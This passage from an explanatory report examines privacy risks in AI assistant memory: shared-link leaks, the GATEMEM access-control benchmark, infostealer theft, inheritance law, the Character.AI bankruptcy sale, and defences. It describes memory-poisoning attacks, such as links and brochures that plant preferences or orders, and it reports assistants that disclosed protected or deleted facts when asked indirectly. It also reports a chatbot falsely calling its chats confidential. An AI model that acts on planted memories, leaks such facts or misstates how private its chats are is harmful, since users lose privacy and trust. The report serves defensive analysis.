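The 6,800 figure is a count of addresses, so the number of sensitive conversations is probably much smaller. Claroc didn't contact the people involved, and some of them may not have minded who saw the page. Claroc found no evidence of misuse but couldn't tell whether anyone else had discovered the links.

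Meta said it had paused sharing while it considered changes to "how these links can be discovered". Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) reports that 40 pages tested after the suspension no longer opened, although their addresses were still on record. Those addresses include the pages' titles, which can themselves reveal personal information, such as a loan application.

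Muse's separate virtual machines did not protect the shared pages, because each user had asked for a copy that other people could open. The exposed pages were conversations, not memory files, but they could still contain remembered facts. Someone who shares a travel plan might not notice that one line mentions her medication. Requiring readers to log in with an invited account would have protected the pages even after the addresses became public, but made sharing less convenient.

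### One memory for many people

In a hospital or office, keeping a separate memory store for each user can defeat the purpose of the assistant. A pharmacist, for example, needs to see the prescription that a doctor mentioned to it an hour earlier. The assistant therefore has to decide, for each question, whether the person asking may have the information.

*GATEMEM* (2026) tests this in invented medical, office, education and household settings. It has 91 long histories, which average about 13 people in 12 roles. The access rules depend on a person's role and relationship to the others. In one medical history, a relative may know when an appointment is but may not see lab results, medication or a doctor's interpretation. People can also change the rules or ask the assistant to forget something as the history goes on. They do so in ordinary language, so the software gets no label marking a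 change in permissions.

The researchers stopped each history at certain points and asked questions, 2,218 in all. The assistant always knew who was asking and received the relevant policy. The questions fell into three groups of similar size:

- Usefulness questions came from people who were entitled to a full answer.
- Access questions sought information that the person wasn't allowed to have. The assistant had to refuse or leave out the protected part.
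- Forgetting questions sought information that someone had asked the assistant to delete. It had to respond that it had no such memory.

If *U* is the share of usefulness questions that the assistant answers properly, and *A* and *F* are its failure rates on the other two groups, the overall score is

*U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*)

An assistant with 90% usefulness, 20% access failures and 10% forgetting failures would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, while one that refused everything would score zero because its usefulness would be zero.

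The table compares two designs using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. "Full history" means the model received the whole history with every question. "Search with rules" means it received past messages selected using information about who was asking and what the policy allowed.

| Setting | Design | Useful answers | Access failures | Forgetting failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Full history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1% |
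| Medical | Search with rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8% |
| Office | Full history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| Office | Search with rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| Education | Full history | 85.6% | 12.8% | 7.8% | 68.8% |
| Education | Search with rules | 22.2% | 9.4% | 16.1% | 16.9% |
| Household | Full history | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 54.0% |
| Household | Search with rules | 39.1% | 14.7% | 14.1% | 28.7% |

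The 80.1% in the medical setting was the best score of any combination of model and design. Even there, about one access question in ten went wrong, which seems far too many for a hospital. A smaller model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, failed 69.0% of access questions in the office setting when it had the full history.

These rates overstate how often assistants revealed something, because an assistant could also fail by choosing the wrong kind of response. For example, an assistant that refused to discuss a deleted fact, when it should have said it had no such memory, failed without leaking anything. The scoring seems reliable. GPT-4o judged the answers, and when people checked a sample, their results differed from GPT-4o's by at most about one percentage point.

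*CIMemories* suggested that storing more leads to more leaks, but *GATEMEM*'s results are more mixed. With GPT-5.4 in the medical setting, the memory tool mem0 failed 28.1% of access questions, nearly three times as many as the full history did, and gave far fewer useful answers. In the office setting, it had about half as many access failures as the full history. One possible reason for the medical result is that permissions in a shared store have to be retrieved too, so a search can give the model a diagnosis but miss the message saying who may see it.

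Many failures came from indirect questions. A closer analysis of the medical cases with GPT-4o-mini found that assistants often refused direct requests for information but disclosed it when asked to clear up a confusion between patients. In one case, a relative asked which of two kinds of medical chart belonged to a patient. Two of the memory systems labelled their answers as redacted but still named a chart type. Yes-or-no questions also often got assistants to confirm deleted information.

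People who share an assistant can also affect each other without any secret getting out. Suppose an accountant tells the office assistant that "revenue" always means revenue after refunds. A month later, a sales manager who counts it before refunds asks for the revenue figures and gets lower numbers than she expects. *GATEMEM* does not measure this contamination separately. It would help to record who gave each instruction and to apply it only to that person's requests unless the team had agreed on it.

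### What Muse learns about people and sends to Meta

Muse keeps users' memories apart, but its instructions also tell it to learn from them to benefit the product. TIME found that Muse analyses the day's conversations every night, in addition to its hourly updates on users and their contacts. The instructions tell it to notice inside jokes and memorable phrases to strengthen its relationship with the user. An example in the instructions records that a user responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

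Isolation has mixed effects on the contacts whom Muse profiles. If two of a woman's friends use Muse, isolation protects her privacy by stopping each friend's agent from reading the other friend's profile of her. But one profile might contain an error that nobody able to recognize it will ever see.

The lessons Muse writes for Meta can carry information out of users' virtual machines, though Muse is instructed to remove identifying details first. According to those instructions, Muse agents "teach each other through shared lessons", but Meta says that each machine is isolated from everyone else's agent and that lessons don't pass directly between machines. Meta also says that it doesn't share Muse data with its advertising system.

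Both descriptions can be true, because a lesson learned from a user's files can affect how other agents behave even if they never open those files. Privacy depends on how much detail the lesson contains. "Short reminders work better late in the evening" could describe millions of people. But a lesson about how to remind a pharmacist in a particular small town to take her epilepsy medication would identify her to people who know her, even without her name.

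A rough calculation shows how quickly details narrow the field. If a service has *N* users and a lesson mentions three unrelated traits, shared by fractions *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of them, the number of users who would have all three by chance is about

*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Suppose there are 10 million users, of whom one in 1,000 is a pharmacist, one in 5,000 lives in the town and one in 100 has epilepsy. If these traits are independent, the expected number of users with all three is 0.02. A real user who matches the lesson is then almost certainly the only one who does. Traits are often related, so the true number could be higher or lower, but a few ordinary details are usually enough to identify one person.

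Meta already knows who its users are, so a lesson that identifies someone matters most if it spreads beyond the company. That could happen if Meta put the lesson into the instructions for every Muse, or trained a model on it and the model later repeated it. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the agent that writes a lesson also has to judge which details would identify someone, and Meta doesn't seem to have published sample lessons or an error rate for this step. It is also unclear how well the agent's instruction about identifying information protects users' contacts. TIME describes it as covering information about users, but a lesson about handling a quarrel could easily describe the other person.

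A safer system might accept only lessons that many agents had reached independently. If Meta kept a lesson only after at least 1,000 users' agents had reported it, the pharmacist's reminder would never qualify, but the one about late evenings probably would. Meta would lose lessons about rare situations, and the rule would work only if the reports hid their details until enough agents had sent the same lesson.

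### Several people, one account

An account's memory store can also contain information from more than one person. Suppose a couple share one ChatGPT account on the family tablet. He asks about symptoms he hasn't told her about, and she asks for a gluten-free recipe. The system stores both details under one user. It may then suggest gluten-free recipes to him, which is harmless, but it may also mention his symptoms when she asks about health insurance, which could do harm.

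Isolation can't prevent this because it compares accounts, and both questions come from the same one. A shared login is harder to handle than *GATEMEM*'s household setting, where the assistant was always given the identity of the family member asking. GPT-5.4 still failed about one access question in six there, even with the full history. On a shared login, the assistant couldn't apply a rule such as "don't tell my wife", because the login wouldn't show whether she was asking.

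Zhang and Ma point out that a household agent with several users has to decide what is appropriate to tell each of them. It therefore needs a way to recognise people, such as separate profiles, a PIN or a voice. Each has drawbacks. People forget to switch profiles, and recognising voices means storing more personal data. Voice recognition can also mistake one sister for another, and the agent would then give one sister's memories to the other even though the voice check had passed.

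Separate accounts are the simplest remedy for adults who each have a device. They work less well for a shared smart speaker in the kitchen or for someone who needs a relative's help to use the assistant. A daughter who manages her father's appointments may need his medication list but have no reason to see what he has said about her brother, and giving her his password lets her see both.

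## Who gets the memories after a theft, a death or a company sale?

A thief, an heir or a company that buys the provider can get a user's whole memory store at once. The thief uses the user's login, the heir asks for the data or already knows the password, and the buyer takes over the provider's servers. The user may have died, or may find out too late to delete anything.

### How people lose an account

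The simplest way into an account is with a stolen password, which the owner may have typed into a fake login page or reused on a site that later leaked it. Thieves can also steal a login token, the code that a service gives a browser after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. A thief who copies the token can often skip both the password and any second login check, because the service treats whoever holds the token as already logged in.

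Criminals collect passwords and tokens in bulk with infostealers, malicious programs that copy them from people's computers. In February 2025, a seller on a criminal forum claimed to have 20 million OpenAI logins. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of a breach of its systems, and the security firm KELA matched a sample to logins that infostealers had already stolen. The 20 million figure came from the seller, so it is weak evidence of how many accounts were at risk.

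A husband who knows the passcode to his wife's phone can read what her AI assistant remembers about her without installing malware, and she won't get a warning about an unfamiliar device because he is using her own phone.

Memory makes all of these intrusions more rewarding, because the intruder can open the summary or ask the assistant about the user instead of reading the old chats. If the user has connected her email, the intruder may be able to search it through the assistant without knowing her email password. An agent like Muse may also let him send messages or buy things.

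### Memory files taken from a computer

In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a security firm that studies infostealers, reported that malware had stolen an agent's memory files from a user's computer. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open source and runs on people's own machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life*, the malware took the victim's email address, a login token for the agent, the device's private key and files that described the agent's character and memories.

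The malware was probably searching for ordinary passwords and keys and picked up the memories by accident, according to Hudson Rock, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The firm expects criminals to start writing tools specifically to steal agents' files. The thief could also have used the stolen token to connect to the agent remotely, but only if the victim's computer accepted outside connections.

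Hudson Rock's evidence about what the memory files contained is weaker. It wrote that they "likely" held daily logs of the victim's activities, private messages and calendar events. It inferred this from instructions telling the agent to be bold about reading, organizing and learning. That is a reasonable guess about an agent with broad access, but the firm published no memories and didn't report that anyone had used them. One infection also isn't enough to estimate how common such thefts are.

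Disk encryption wouldn't have helped much, because an infostealer usually runs while the owner is logged in and the files are readable. For the same reason, it wouldn't do much to protect Claude Code's notes.

### What a password change leaves behind

If the woman with epilepsy finds chats in her account that she didn't write, she should remove any infostealer from her laptop, or switch to a clean device, before changing her password. Otherwise the malware may steal the new password too.

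| What she does | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the malware | Further theft from that computer | Everything already taken |
| Changes the password | New logins with the old one | Possibly sessions that are already open |
| Signs out of all devices | Use of stolen login tokens | Copies, and any changes to her memories |
| Turns on a second login check | Most logins with a stolen password alone | Theft of new tokens by malware |
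| Reviews saved memories and recent chats | False entries that she recognises | Planted memories that she misses |
| Disconnects email and other apps | Further access to them through the assistant | Messages that the intruder has already read or sent |

The large providers offer most of these steps. ChatGPT users can sign out of all their devices at once, though this can take up to half an hour. Google and Meta let users see which devices are logged in and remove the ones they don't recognise. Claude has generally relied on emailed login links or accounts with other companies instead of its own passwords, so a Claude user has to secure her email first. An intruder who still controls her mailbox can request a new link as soon as she signs him out.

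Connected apps need checking both in the assistant and in the apps themselves. She can disconnect her mailbox in the assistant's settings, then look in the mailbox's own security settings for access she doesn't remember granting. If the intruder used the assistant to forward emails or share a file, she has to undo that in the email or file-sharing service.

None of these steps recovers a copy. She can replace a password, but the thief will still know about her epilepsy.

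The same steps can be dangerous for someone with an abusive partner, because the partner will notice being locked out and may demand to know why. The person at risk may need to get help and find a safe device before changing anything.

### Who has authority after a death

Most US states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law from 2015. It tells a company whose instructions to follow when a user dies, in this order:

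1. What the user chose in the company's own online tool for this purpose.
2. What the user wrote in a will, trust or similar document.
3. The company's terms of service.

The tool overrides even a later will if the user could change the setting at any time. If a man names his brother in the tool in 2024 and leaves all his digital accounts to his wife in a 2026 will, the company should follow the tool. The company can choose whether to give full access, partial access or a copy, and it doesn't have to hand over anything the user had deleted.

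The act restricts access to messages more than to other digital property. An executor generally needs the dead user's consent or a court order to see the contents of messages, but can usually get access to other property unless the user or a court has prohibited it.

How an assistant's memory fits into this scheme is unclear, and no court appears to have decided the question. A chat somewhat resembles an exchange of messages, although only one party is a person. A memory summary is closer to a document that nobody sent to anyone. An executor could therefore argue for access to the summary even without the consent needed for the chats. That would be odd, because one page of summary may reveal more than any single chat.

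The strict rule for messages exists because of an older federal law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars many online services from disclosing the contents of communications unless an exception applies, such as the consent of the sender or recipient. A dead user can't consent, and for years companies cited the law when they refused requests from families.

The leading case on this problem is *Ajemian v. Yahoo*, which the highest court in Massachusetts decided in 2017. John Ajemian had died without a will in 2006. His brother and sister were handling his estate and wanted the emails in his Yahoo account. Yahoo argued that the federal law prohibited disclosure and that its terms of service allowed it to refuse in any case.

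The court held that the siblings could consent on his behalf, so the 1986 law allowed Yahoo to hand over the emails but didn't require it to. Eleven years after the death, the court sent the dispute over Yahoo's terms back to a lower court. Families who want an assistant's memories face the same two questions of whether the law permits disclosure and whether the company's terms let it refuse. Whether the 1986 law covers conversations with an assistant at all is also unsettled.

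The gap is wider in Europe, where the GDPR doesn't apply to the personal data of dead people (Recital 27), though member states may make their own rules. While he was alive, the man in Lyon could ask OpenAI to erase everything about his bankruptcy, but his children don't inherit that right under the GDPR. France has filled part of the gap. People there can leave instructions about their data, and if they leave none, their heirs can get the data they need to settle the estate. Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou found in *Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* (2025) that most privacy and AI laws don't cover the dead.

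### Tools for naming an heir

For years, Apple, Google and Facebook have let users plan what happens to their accounts after they die. The tools differ mainly in how much the person a user chooses can see.

| Company | Tool | What the chosen person gets | Assistant memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Legacy Contact | Photos, messages, notes, files and backups, but not saved passwords | No access to accounts with other AI companies |
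| Google | Inactive Account Manager | Data the user selected, after a period of inactivity the user set | Unclear for Gemini's memory |
| Meta | Legacy contact on Facebook | Control of a memorial profile, but not private messages | No tool announced for Muse |
| OpenAI | None announced | – | No way to name an heir |
| Anthropic | None announced | – | No way to name an heir |

Van Kempen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the big companies' legacy tools didn't extend to AI platforms, and that the AI platforms' own deletion controls were designed for a living user. No announcement since then appears to have changed this for ChatGPT or Claude.

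Without an online tool, the first step in the American order of authority is missing, so much depends on the will. Most wills probably don't mention an AI assistant, which leaves the decision to terms of service written mainly for living customers. OpenAI's terms help heirs by giving users ownership of what they type and the answers they receive, but they also forbid users to share their login.

In practice, many families will use the dead person's phone. This is quicker than a court case and may be the only way to reach memories that the provider can't decrypt. But it gives the family everything, whatever the user would have wanted, and favours whoever knows the passcode over the person named in the will.

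### Stein-Erik Soelberg's chats

A California lawsuit shows how important a dead user's conversations can be. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. He had posted some of his ChatGPT conversations on social media. In December, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft in San Francisco.

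The bank used the posted conversations to argue that ChatGPT had accepted "every seed" of his delusions and built them into a world that took over his life (Courthouse News). It also claimed that ChatGPT had turned him against his mother when it should have recognised the danger (Fortune, 2025). The bank said that OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history.

The complete record could help either side. Soelberg chose what to post, so the missing chats might show ChatGPT urging him to get help or making things worse. Any memories ChatGPT stored about his mother could show which assumptions carried over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI controls the full record and the family has only what Soelberg made public, which makes things difficult for the bank.

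OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking but doesn't seem to have publicly explained why it withheld the chats. It could make a reasonable case for that decision. The bank represents Adams, who was not the account holder, and a company that gave a user's private conversations to anyone with a claim against it would be failing its other users. The chats may also contain private information about people unconnected to the case. If the Stored Communications Act applies, disclosing them without valid consent could be illegal.

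That case became weaker on 29 December 2025, when Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court. The estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, announced the suit in *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*. Emily Lyons, who brought it for the estate, says that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg his mother was trying to kill him. Under the reasoning in *Ajemian*, someone in her position can consent to disclosure on his behalf, although a Massachusetts ruling doesn't bind a California court. A judge could also allow only the lawyers and experts to see the disclosed material, which would address much of the concern about other people's privacy.

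On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the federal suit to go ahead alongside the state one. According to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, he found "substantial doubt" that the mother's case would resolve the claims of the son's estate. Neither court appears to have published a decision on who may see the full chats.

### What heirs should be able to see

Heirs often have good reasons to want a memory store. It may be the only place that mentions a life insurance policy or an unpaid debt, and in a case like Soelberg's it may be evidence. Some relatives will want to keep it, as they would keep letters.

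Unlike the letters a dead person leaves behind, the memories were written by the assistant, and some of them will be wrong. For example, the assistant might record that a father regretted having children when he had only asked for help with a short story about a character who did. If his daughter reads the summary after his death, she can't ask him whether he ever said so.

People also tell assistants things because they expect that no relative will read them. A man who asked about symptoms he was hiding from his wife might have wanted her to know after his death, or might have dreaded it. His silence is weak evidence of either preference, because OpenAI and Anthropic never asked him to choose.

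A dead user's memories can also include information about living people. If Muse kept a file on a quarrel between two brothers and one of them died, the surviving brother might inherit an account of his own faults, and their sister might learn what both had said about her. In Europe, she would still have rights over the data Meta held about her, because a death ends the GDPR's protection only for the person who died, but she would have to know the file existed before she could use those rights.

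Van Kempen and colleagues suggest that heirs could have the data deleted, receive it, or be paid its value without seeing it. They want users to choose in advance through a "digital will". They want providers to delete the data, including from search indexes, within 30 days of an heir's request and then report to the person the user had named. They also want providers to remove the data's influence from their models on a similar schedule, which is much harder to do and to prove.

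Another reason to limit what heirs and companies can do with the data is that it could be used to imitate the dead person. Someone used Character.AI to create a chatbot that imitated Jennifer, a young woman who had been killed, without her family's consent. A memory store would make such an imitation more convincing because it could include the person's habits, private worries and way of talking about friends.

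When the user has left no instructions, the best default is probably close to the French one. The executor could get the information needed to settle the estate, and could have the rest deleted after a waiting period but not browse through it. Limiting access at first is safer because a provider can disclose more later if a court orders it to, but can't take back a diagnosis the family has already read. The waiting period matters because quick deletion could destroy evidence in a case like Soelberg's, and an heir who asks for deletion may have something to hide.

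The drawback is that somebody has to pick out the relevant information. If the executor does it, she has to read everything. If the assistant does it, it has to judge what belongs in the answer, and models did badly at that on the CIMemories benchmark. An employee of the provider would be more reliable than the assistant, but a stranger would then be reading the dead person's private information.

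### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, has become the first big test of what happens to users' conversations when a chatbot company fails. Van Kempen and colleagues note that the company keeps these conversations partly for personalization, so they are part of its memory store. The characters include supposed therapists and doctors, and users have told them about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

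Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to a government filing, it had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on the service (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026). On 14 October, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale should protect users (Illinois Attorney General, *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY*, 2026).

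Under American bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy prohibits transferring personal information to outsiders, the company can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or with a judge's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed. The judge also has to consider whether the sale would break other laws. These protections may not apply if the policy already allows the transfer.

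Character.AI argued that its policy allowed it to sell user chats in bankruptcy, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". Attorneys general cited its statement that "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

The Trustee also quoted the product itself. When users asked a chatbot whether their conversations were private, it described itself as a "safe, confidential space" and said it wouldn't share anything without their permission. The company had built a product that gave users a false answer, and many of them would ask the chatbot before reading the privacy policy. This matters even though a chatbot's answer isn't company policy and the company could argue that nobody should treat it as one.

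At first the judge only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. By 18 November the court had ordered the appointment, and the Trustee had chosen Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a release from Oregon's justice department, says she advises the court on how any sale would affect users' privacy; she can't block the sale herself.

### The attorneys general's objection

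Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the likely buyer, was formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI named it as a lead bidder, with an offer of $10 million. The contract identified no parent company or investors. The company later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

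The contract left users with few protections. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes three terms that matter for them:

- The court had to approve the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".
- Character.AI made promises about users' consent and age checks, but these lapsed when the sale closed.
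- The buyer made no commitment in the contract to any privacy or safety rules afterwards.

The states had asked for nine conditions on any sale. An earlier template for the contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

In late November, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general formally objected to the sale. It covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The buyer would get each user's chats, profile and IP address, along with the risk scores the company had assigned to users it had flagged. Those scores are derived data, and users who had never seen their scores could hardly have asked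 the company to correct them.

Their main complaint was that the deal didn't limit what the buyer could do next. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports their view that the buyer wouldn't have to honour requests to delete data and could sell the chats again. State privacy laws might still give some users a right to deletion, depending on the buyer's size and business, but users would have to find out who the buyer was and make the request themselves.

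Character.AI replied after the auction that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the service running, and people who have talked to a character for years would lose that character if their chats were not transferred. That is a good reason to transfer the chats, and many users would probably agree if asked. But the company could have moved each person's chats when that person next logged in and accepted the new owner. Instead, the signed contract required an order that made such consent unnecessary.

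### Which data moves

Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

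Smirks and Pangs would receive adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories, but not the accounts of users under 18 or the data associated with them. This exclusion is a concession to the attorneys general, who had objected in November to a sale that included minors' accounts and data.

The exclusion is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of its users' ages. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025, which gave teenagers a reason to claim to be older. The company may count a 15-year-old who did so as an adult. A 19-year-old who wrote about self-harm at 16 has an adult account containing chats from when they were a minor. The announcement doesn't explain how the company will handle either case.

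It also leaves open what happens to the minors' data that stays behind. A bankrupt company with no remaining business has little reason to keep the data and few staff to protect it, but lawsuits over children's deaths may require it to preserve some of the chats as evidence. Character.AI has also used conversations to improve its models, which are part of the sale, so the buyer may get models influenced by the minors' chats even if it never receives the chats.

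The price of more than $32 million works out to about $1.70 for each US account not registered to minors. It also covers the app, the brand and the models, so the buyer is presumably paying less than that for a person's entire history of conversations.

A bankruptcy sale can come with stronger limits. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder Anne Wojcicki and a non-profit research institute won its customers' DNA data at auction in June 2025 for $305 million. The buyers agreed to new limits on how the data could be used, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). Smirks and Pangs has said it is committed to Character.AI's existing privacy standards, but it could abandon a general statement made after an auction much more easily than a condition in a court order.

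The court can still add such conditions. It is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month. Adults who don't want the new owner to have their chats can ask Character.AI to delete them before then, though the company may keep some data for legal or safety reasons.

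## Which design and audit practices reduce the risk?

Character.AI's users can still ask the company to delete their chats before the sale closes, but deletion is the last chance to limit the harm a memory can do. A provider can also step in earlier, when the assistant is about to save something, when a search retrieves it, or when the assistant sends it to a tool. Researchers have measured how well some of these defences work but have only proposed others. In their survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues call the check before saving "the missing gate" and call rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad memory, "the rarest capability".

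In the table, "tested" means that researchers have published a measurement, nearly always from a laboratory.

| Defence | Failure it addresses | Status | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming or refusing a save | Planted memories | Tested in part | Requests that seem to come from the user |
| Recording each memory's origin | Planted notes that look like the user's own | One form tested | False statements from trusted sources |
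| Keeping facts apart from instructions | Standing orders from strangers | Proposed | False facts |
| Limiting scope | Memories reaching the wrong person or task | Tested, with mixed results | Harmless records that combine |
| Expiry dates | Old details in a stolen or sold memory store | Proposed | Anything taken before the date |
| Asking for a second login | Someone else using an unlocked device | Proposed | Malware, and attacks after the user logs in |
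| Checking what goes to tools | Extraction through connectors | Tested in part | Details the tool could plausibly need |
| Deleting derived data | Copies that remain after deletion | Tested | Independent records and trained models |

### Before the assistant saves anything

An assistant can ask the user before it saves a note. In the donated ChatGPT data that Dash and colleagues analysed, the average user with saved memories would have been asked about 31 times. Everyone in the study had at least 90 days of active use, so that is at most about one question every three days, which most people could put up with. If the assistant keeps a memory summary instead, the user would have to approve a page of prose after every rewrite and would probably soon stop reading it.

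Software can check whether an assistant's actions fit what the user asked for. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes one such feature, Task Adherence. If a user asks Copilot to summarize a supplier's brochure and it tries to save a preference for that supplier, the action doesn't fit the request. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published how often the feature catches such mismatches or blocks memories the user wanted. It may miss the marketing links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, because those links put the request to remember the company in the user's own message.

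Training the model to ignore instructions in outside text isn't enough by itself, as the MEMGHOST test showed.

A filter that refused every save would stop all planted memories, so a fair test needs harmless cases too. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), which proposes a defence based on how much authority each memory has, uses a test collection with 3,241 attacks and 2,999 harmless cases. The user asks the agent to remember something in only 249 of the harmless cases. In 2,607, a web page, email or other outside text suggests a fact about the user, as a receipt for running shoes might suggest that she runs. One score is the share of these cases in which the agent answers without stating the suggestion as fact. An attack counts as successful only if the answer endorses or acts on the planted memory, so an agent doesn't fail for accurately reporting what a brochure said.

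Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking it, delete memories they don't recognise, and consider resetting memory after clicking a questionable link. Companies can search their email and Teams messages for links that open an assistant with a prefilled request to remember something. These searches find attempts to plant memories, but someone still has to check each employee's memories to see whether any succeeded.

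### Recording where a memory came from

A provenance record gives the source and date of each memory. If an assistant read a brochure and noted that a woman prefers a certain supplier, the record would name the brochure and the date, and she could see that she never said it. A provider that learned of a malicious page could also use these records to find every memory that came from it.

Some products keep a partial record of where memories come from. According to TinyFish's *Memory as a write path*, Cloudflare's memory service for developers gives the session and time each memory came from, and GitHub links memories about a software project to the code that supports them. Neither company shows the person reading an answer which memory each claim is based on, who contributed that memory and under what conditions.

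Microsoft 365 Copilot now records memory updates in the audit logs that a company's security staff already use. This appears to be new, since Microsoft's documentation from May described no log of memory actions. Microsoft wants staff to be able to trace a memory from the content Copilot read to its effect on later answers, but a log entry showing that a memory changed identifies neither that content nor that effect.

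The clearest measurement of a provenance label comes from a simple warning. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* (2026) reports controlled tests by Shub Argha of the company Arcade.dev. When a warning told an agent that stored text came from another agent, one kind of contamination fell from 88.8% to 33.3%. That is a big drop, but an agent may read such text many times. If each reading carries the remaining risk independently, the chance of at least one contamination in three readings is

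1 − (1 − 0.333)³ ≈ 70%

The foundation rightly calls the warning a terrible security boundary. The risk also grows with the number of agents. Security specialists Kaharova and Komenda (2026) describe a shift towards groups of agents that share workspaces and trust each other's output.

Labels are hard to preserve when the assistant rewrites its memories. If it summarises nine of the user's messages and one web page, the summary needs the label of the least trusted source, or the assistant will trust the page's content as if it came from the user. Ding and colleagues propose rules of this kind, which require a rewritten memory to keep its provenance and be available no more widely than the original. But applying such a rule strictly to a profile built from hundreds of chats and emails could mark almost every sentence as untrusted.

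A label would also have to survive a move from one provider to another, which requires a common format. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes a data model that doesn't depend on any one provider. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit for discussion, and it expires in January 2027.

### Keeping facts apart from instructions

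Rehberger's 2024 attack on the ChatGPT Mac app worked because ChatGPT followed an instruction it found among its notes about the user. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* recommends keeping approved instructions, lasting facts and working notes separate. An assistant built this way could treat only the approved instructions as standing orders and let only the user add to them.

This remains a proposal. It should stop a planted order, but it would miss the false note about the supplier, which contains no order. Many true memories also fall between facts and orders. For example, "The user has a gluten allergy" is a fact, but the assistant should act on it in every recipe.

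The separation can also disappear when the assistant answers a question, because the model receives everything as one continuous text. Ordinary software would then have to restrict the actions that a fact can lead the model to take, for example by blocking any payment that no approved instruction covers. This would interrupt users more often, because they would have to approve payments that the assistant could otherwise have made by itself.

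### Limits on scope and time

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) considers a system in which several people use several agents. A memory can belong to everyone, to one user, to one agent, or to one user's dealings with one agent. Under the paper's privacy rule, protected personal details may be kept only in memory that belongs to the person they concern or to that person's dealings with one agent. Issued identifiers, such as passport numbers, may not be stored in memory at all. To test the rule, the researchers plant private details in the files an agent works with.

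A scope limit is stronger if ordinary software enforces it before any memory reaches the model. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes doing this by checking who will receive the answer. If a relative asked a clinic's assistant about a patient's lab results, the model couldn't reveal them because it wouldn't have received them.

In the closest test so far, the medical cases in *GATEMEM*, GPT-5.4 gave far fewer useful answers when a search took account of the access rules than when the model received the whole history, and it made about as many access errors. A strict block might reduce the errors, but the search would still have to find the messages that the person asking is allowed to see.

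Changing the model doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues gave seven models the same retrieved records in the MemJoin test, where individually harmless records together reveal a private fact. Disclosure rates ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%, and every memory system led to some disclosures in every setting they tried. Limiting each memory to one purpose would help if it kept those records apart, but a user's appointment date and programme code might both belong under "health".

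RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once nobody needs it. An expiry date does this automatically. If an assistant saves *r* notes a month and deletes each one after *L* months, the memory store stops growing at

*r* × *L*

notes. At ten notes a month with a six-month limit, a thief who breaks in after three years finds 60 notes instead of 360. This is only arithmetic, and no one seems to have published a test of expiry dates in a consumer assistant. One limit for everything would also delete the gluten allergy along with last winter's travel plans, so the software would have to sort memories by how long they stay useful.

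Microsoft's documentation from May excluded memory from the deletion schedules for chats, but in a June post the company promised that memory comes under the same retention rules as email and chat. Administrators would be wise to test on a dummy account whether those rules apply to memory before relying on them.

### A second login for sensitive memories

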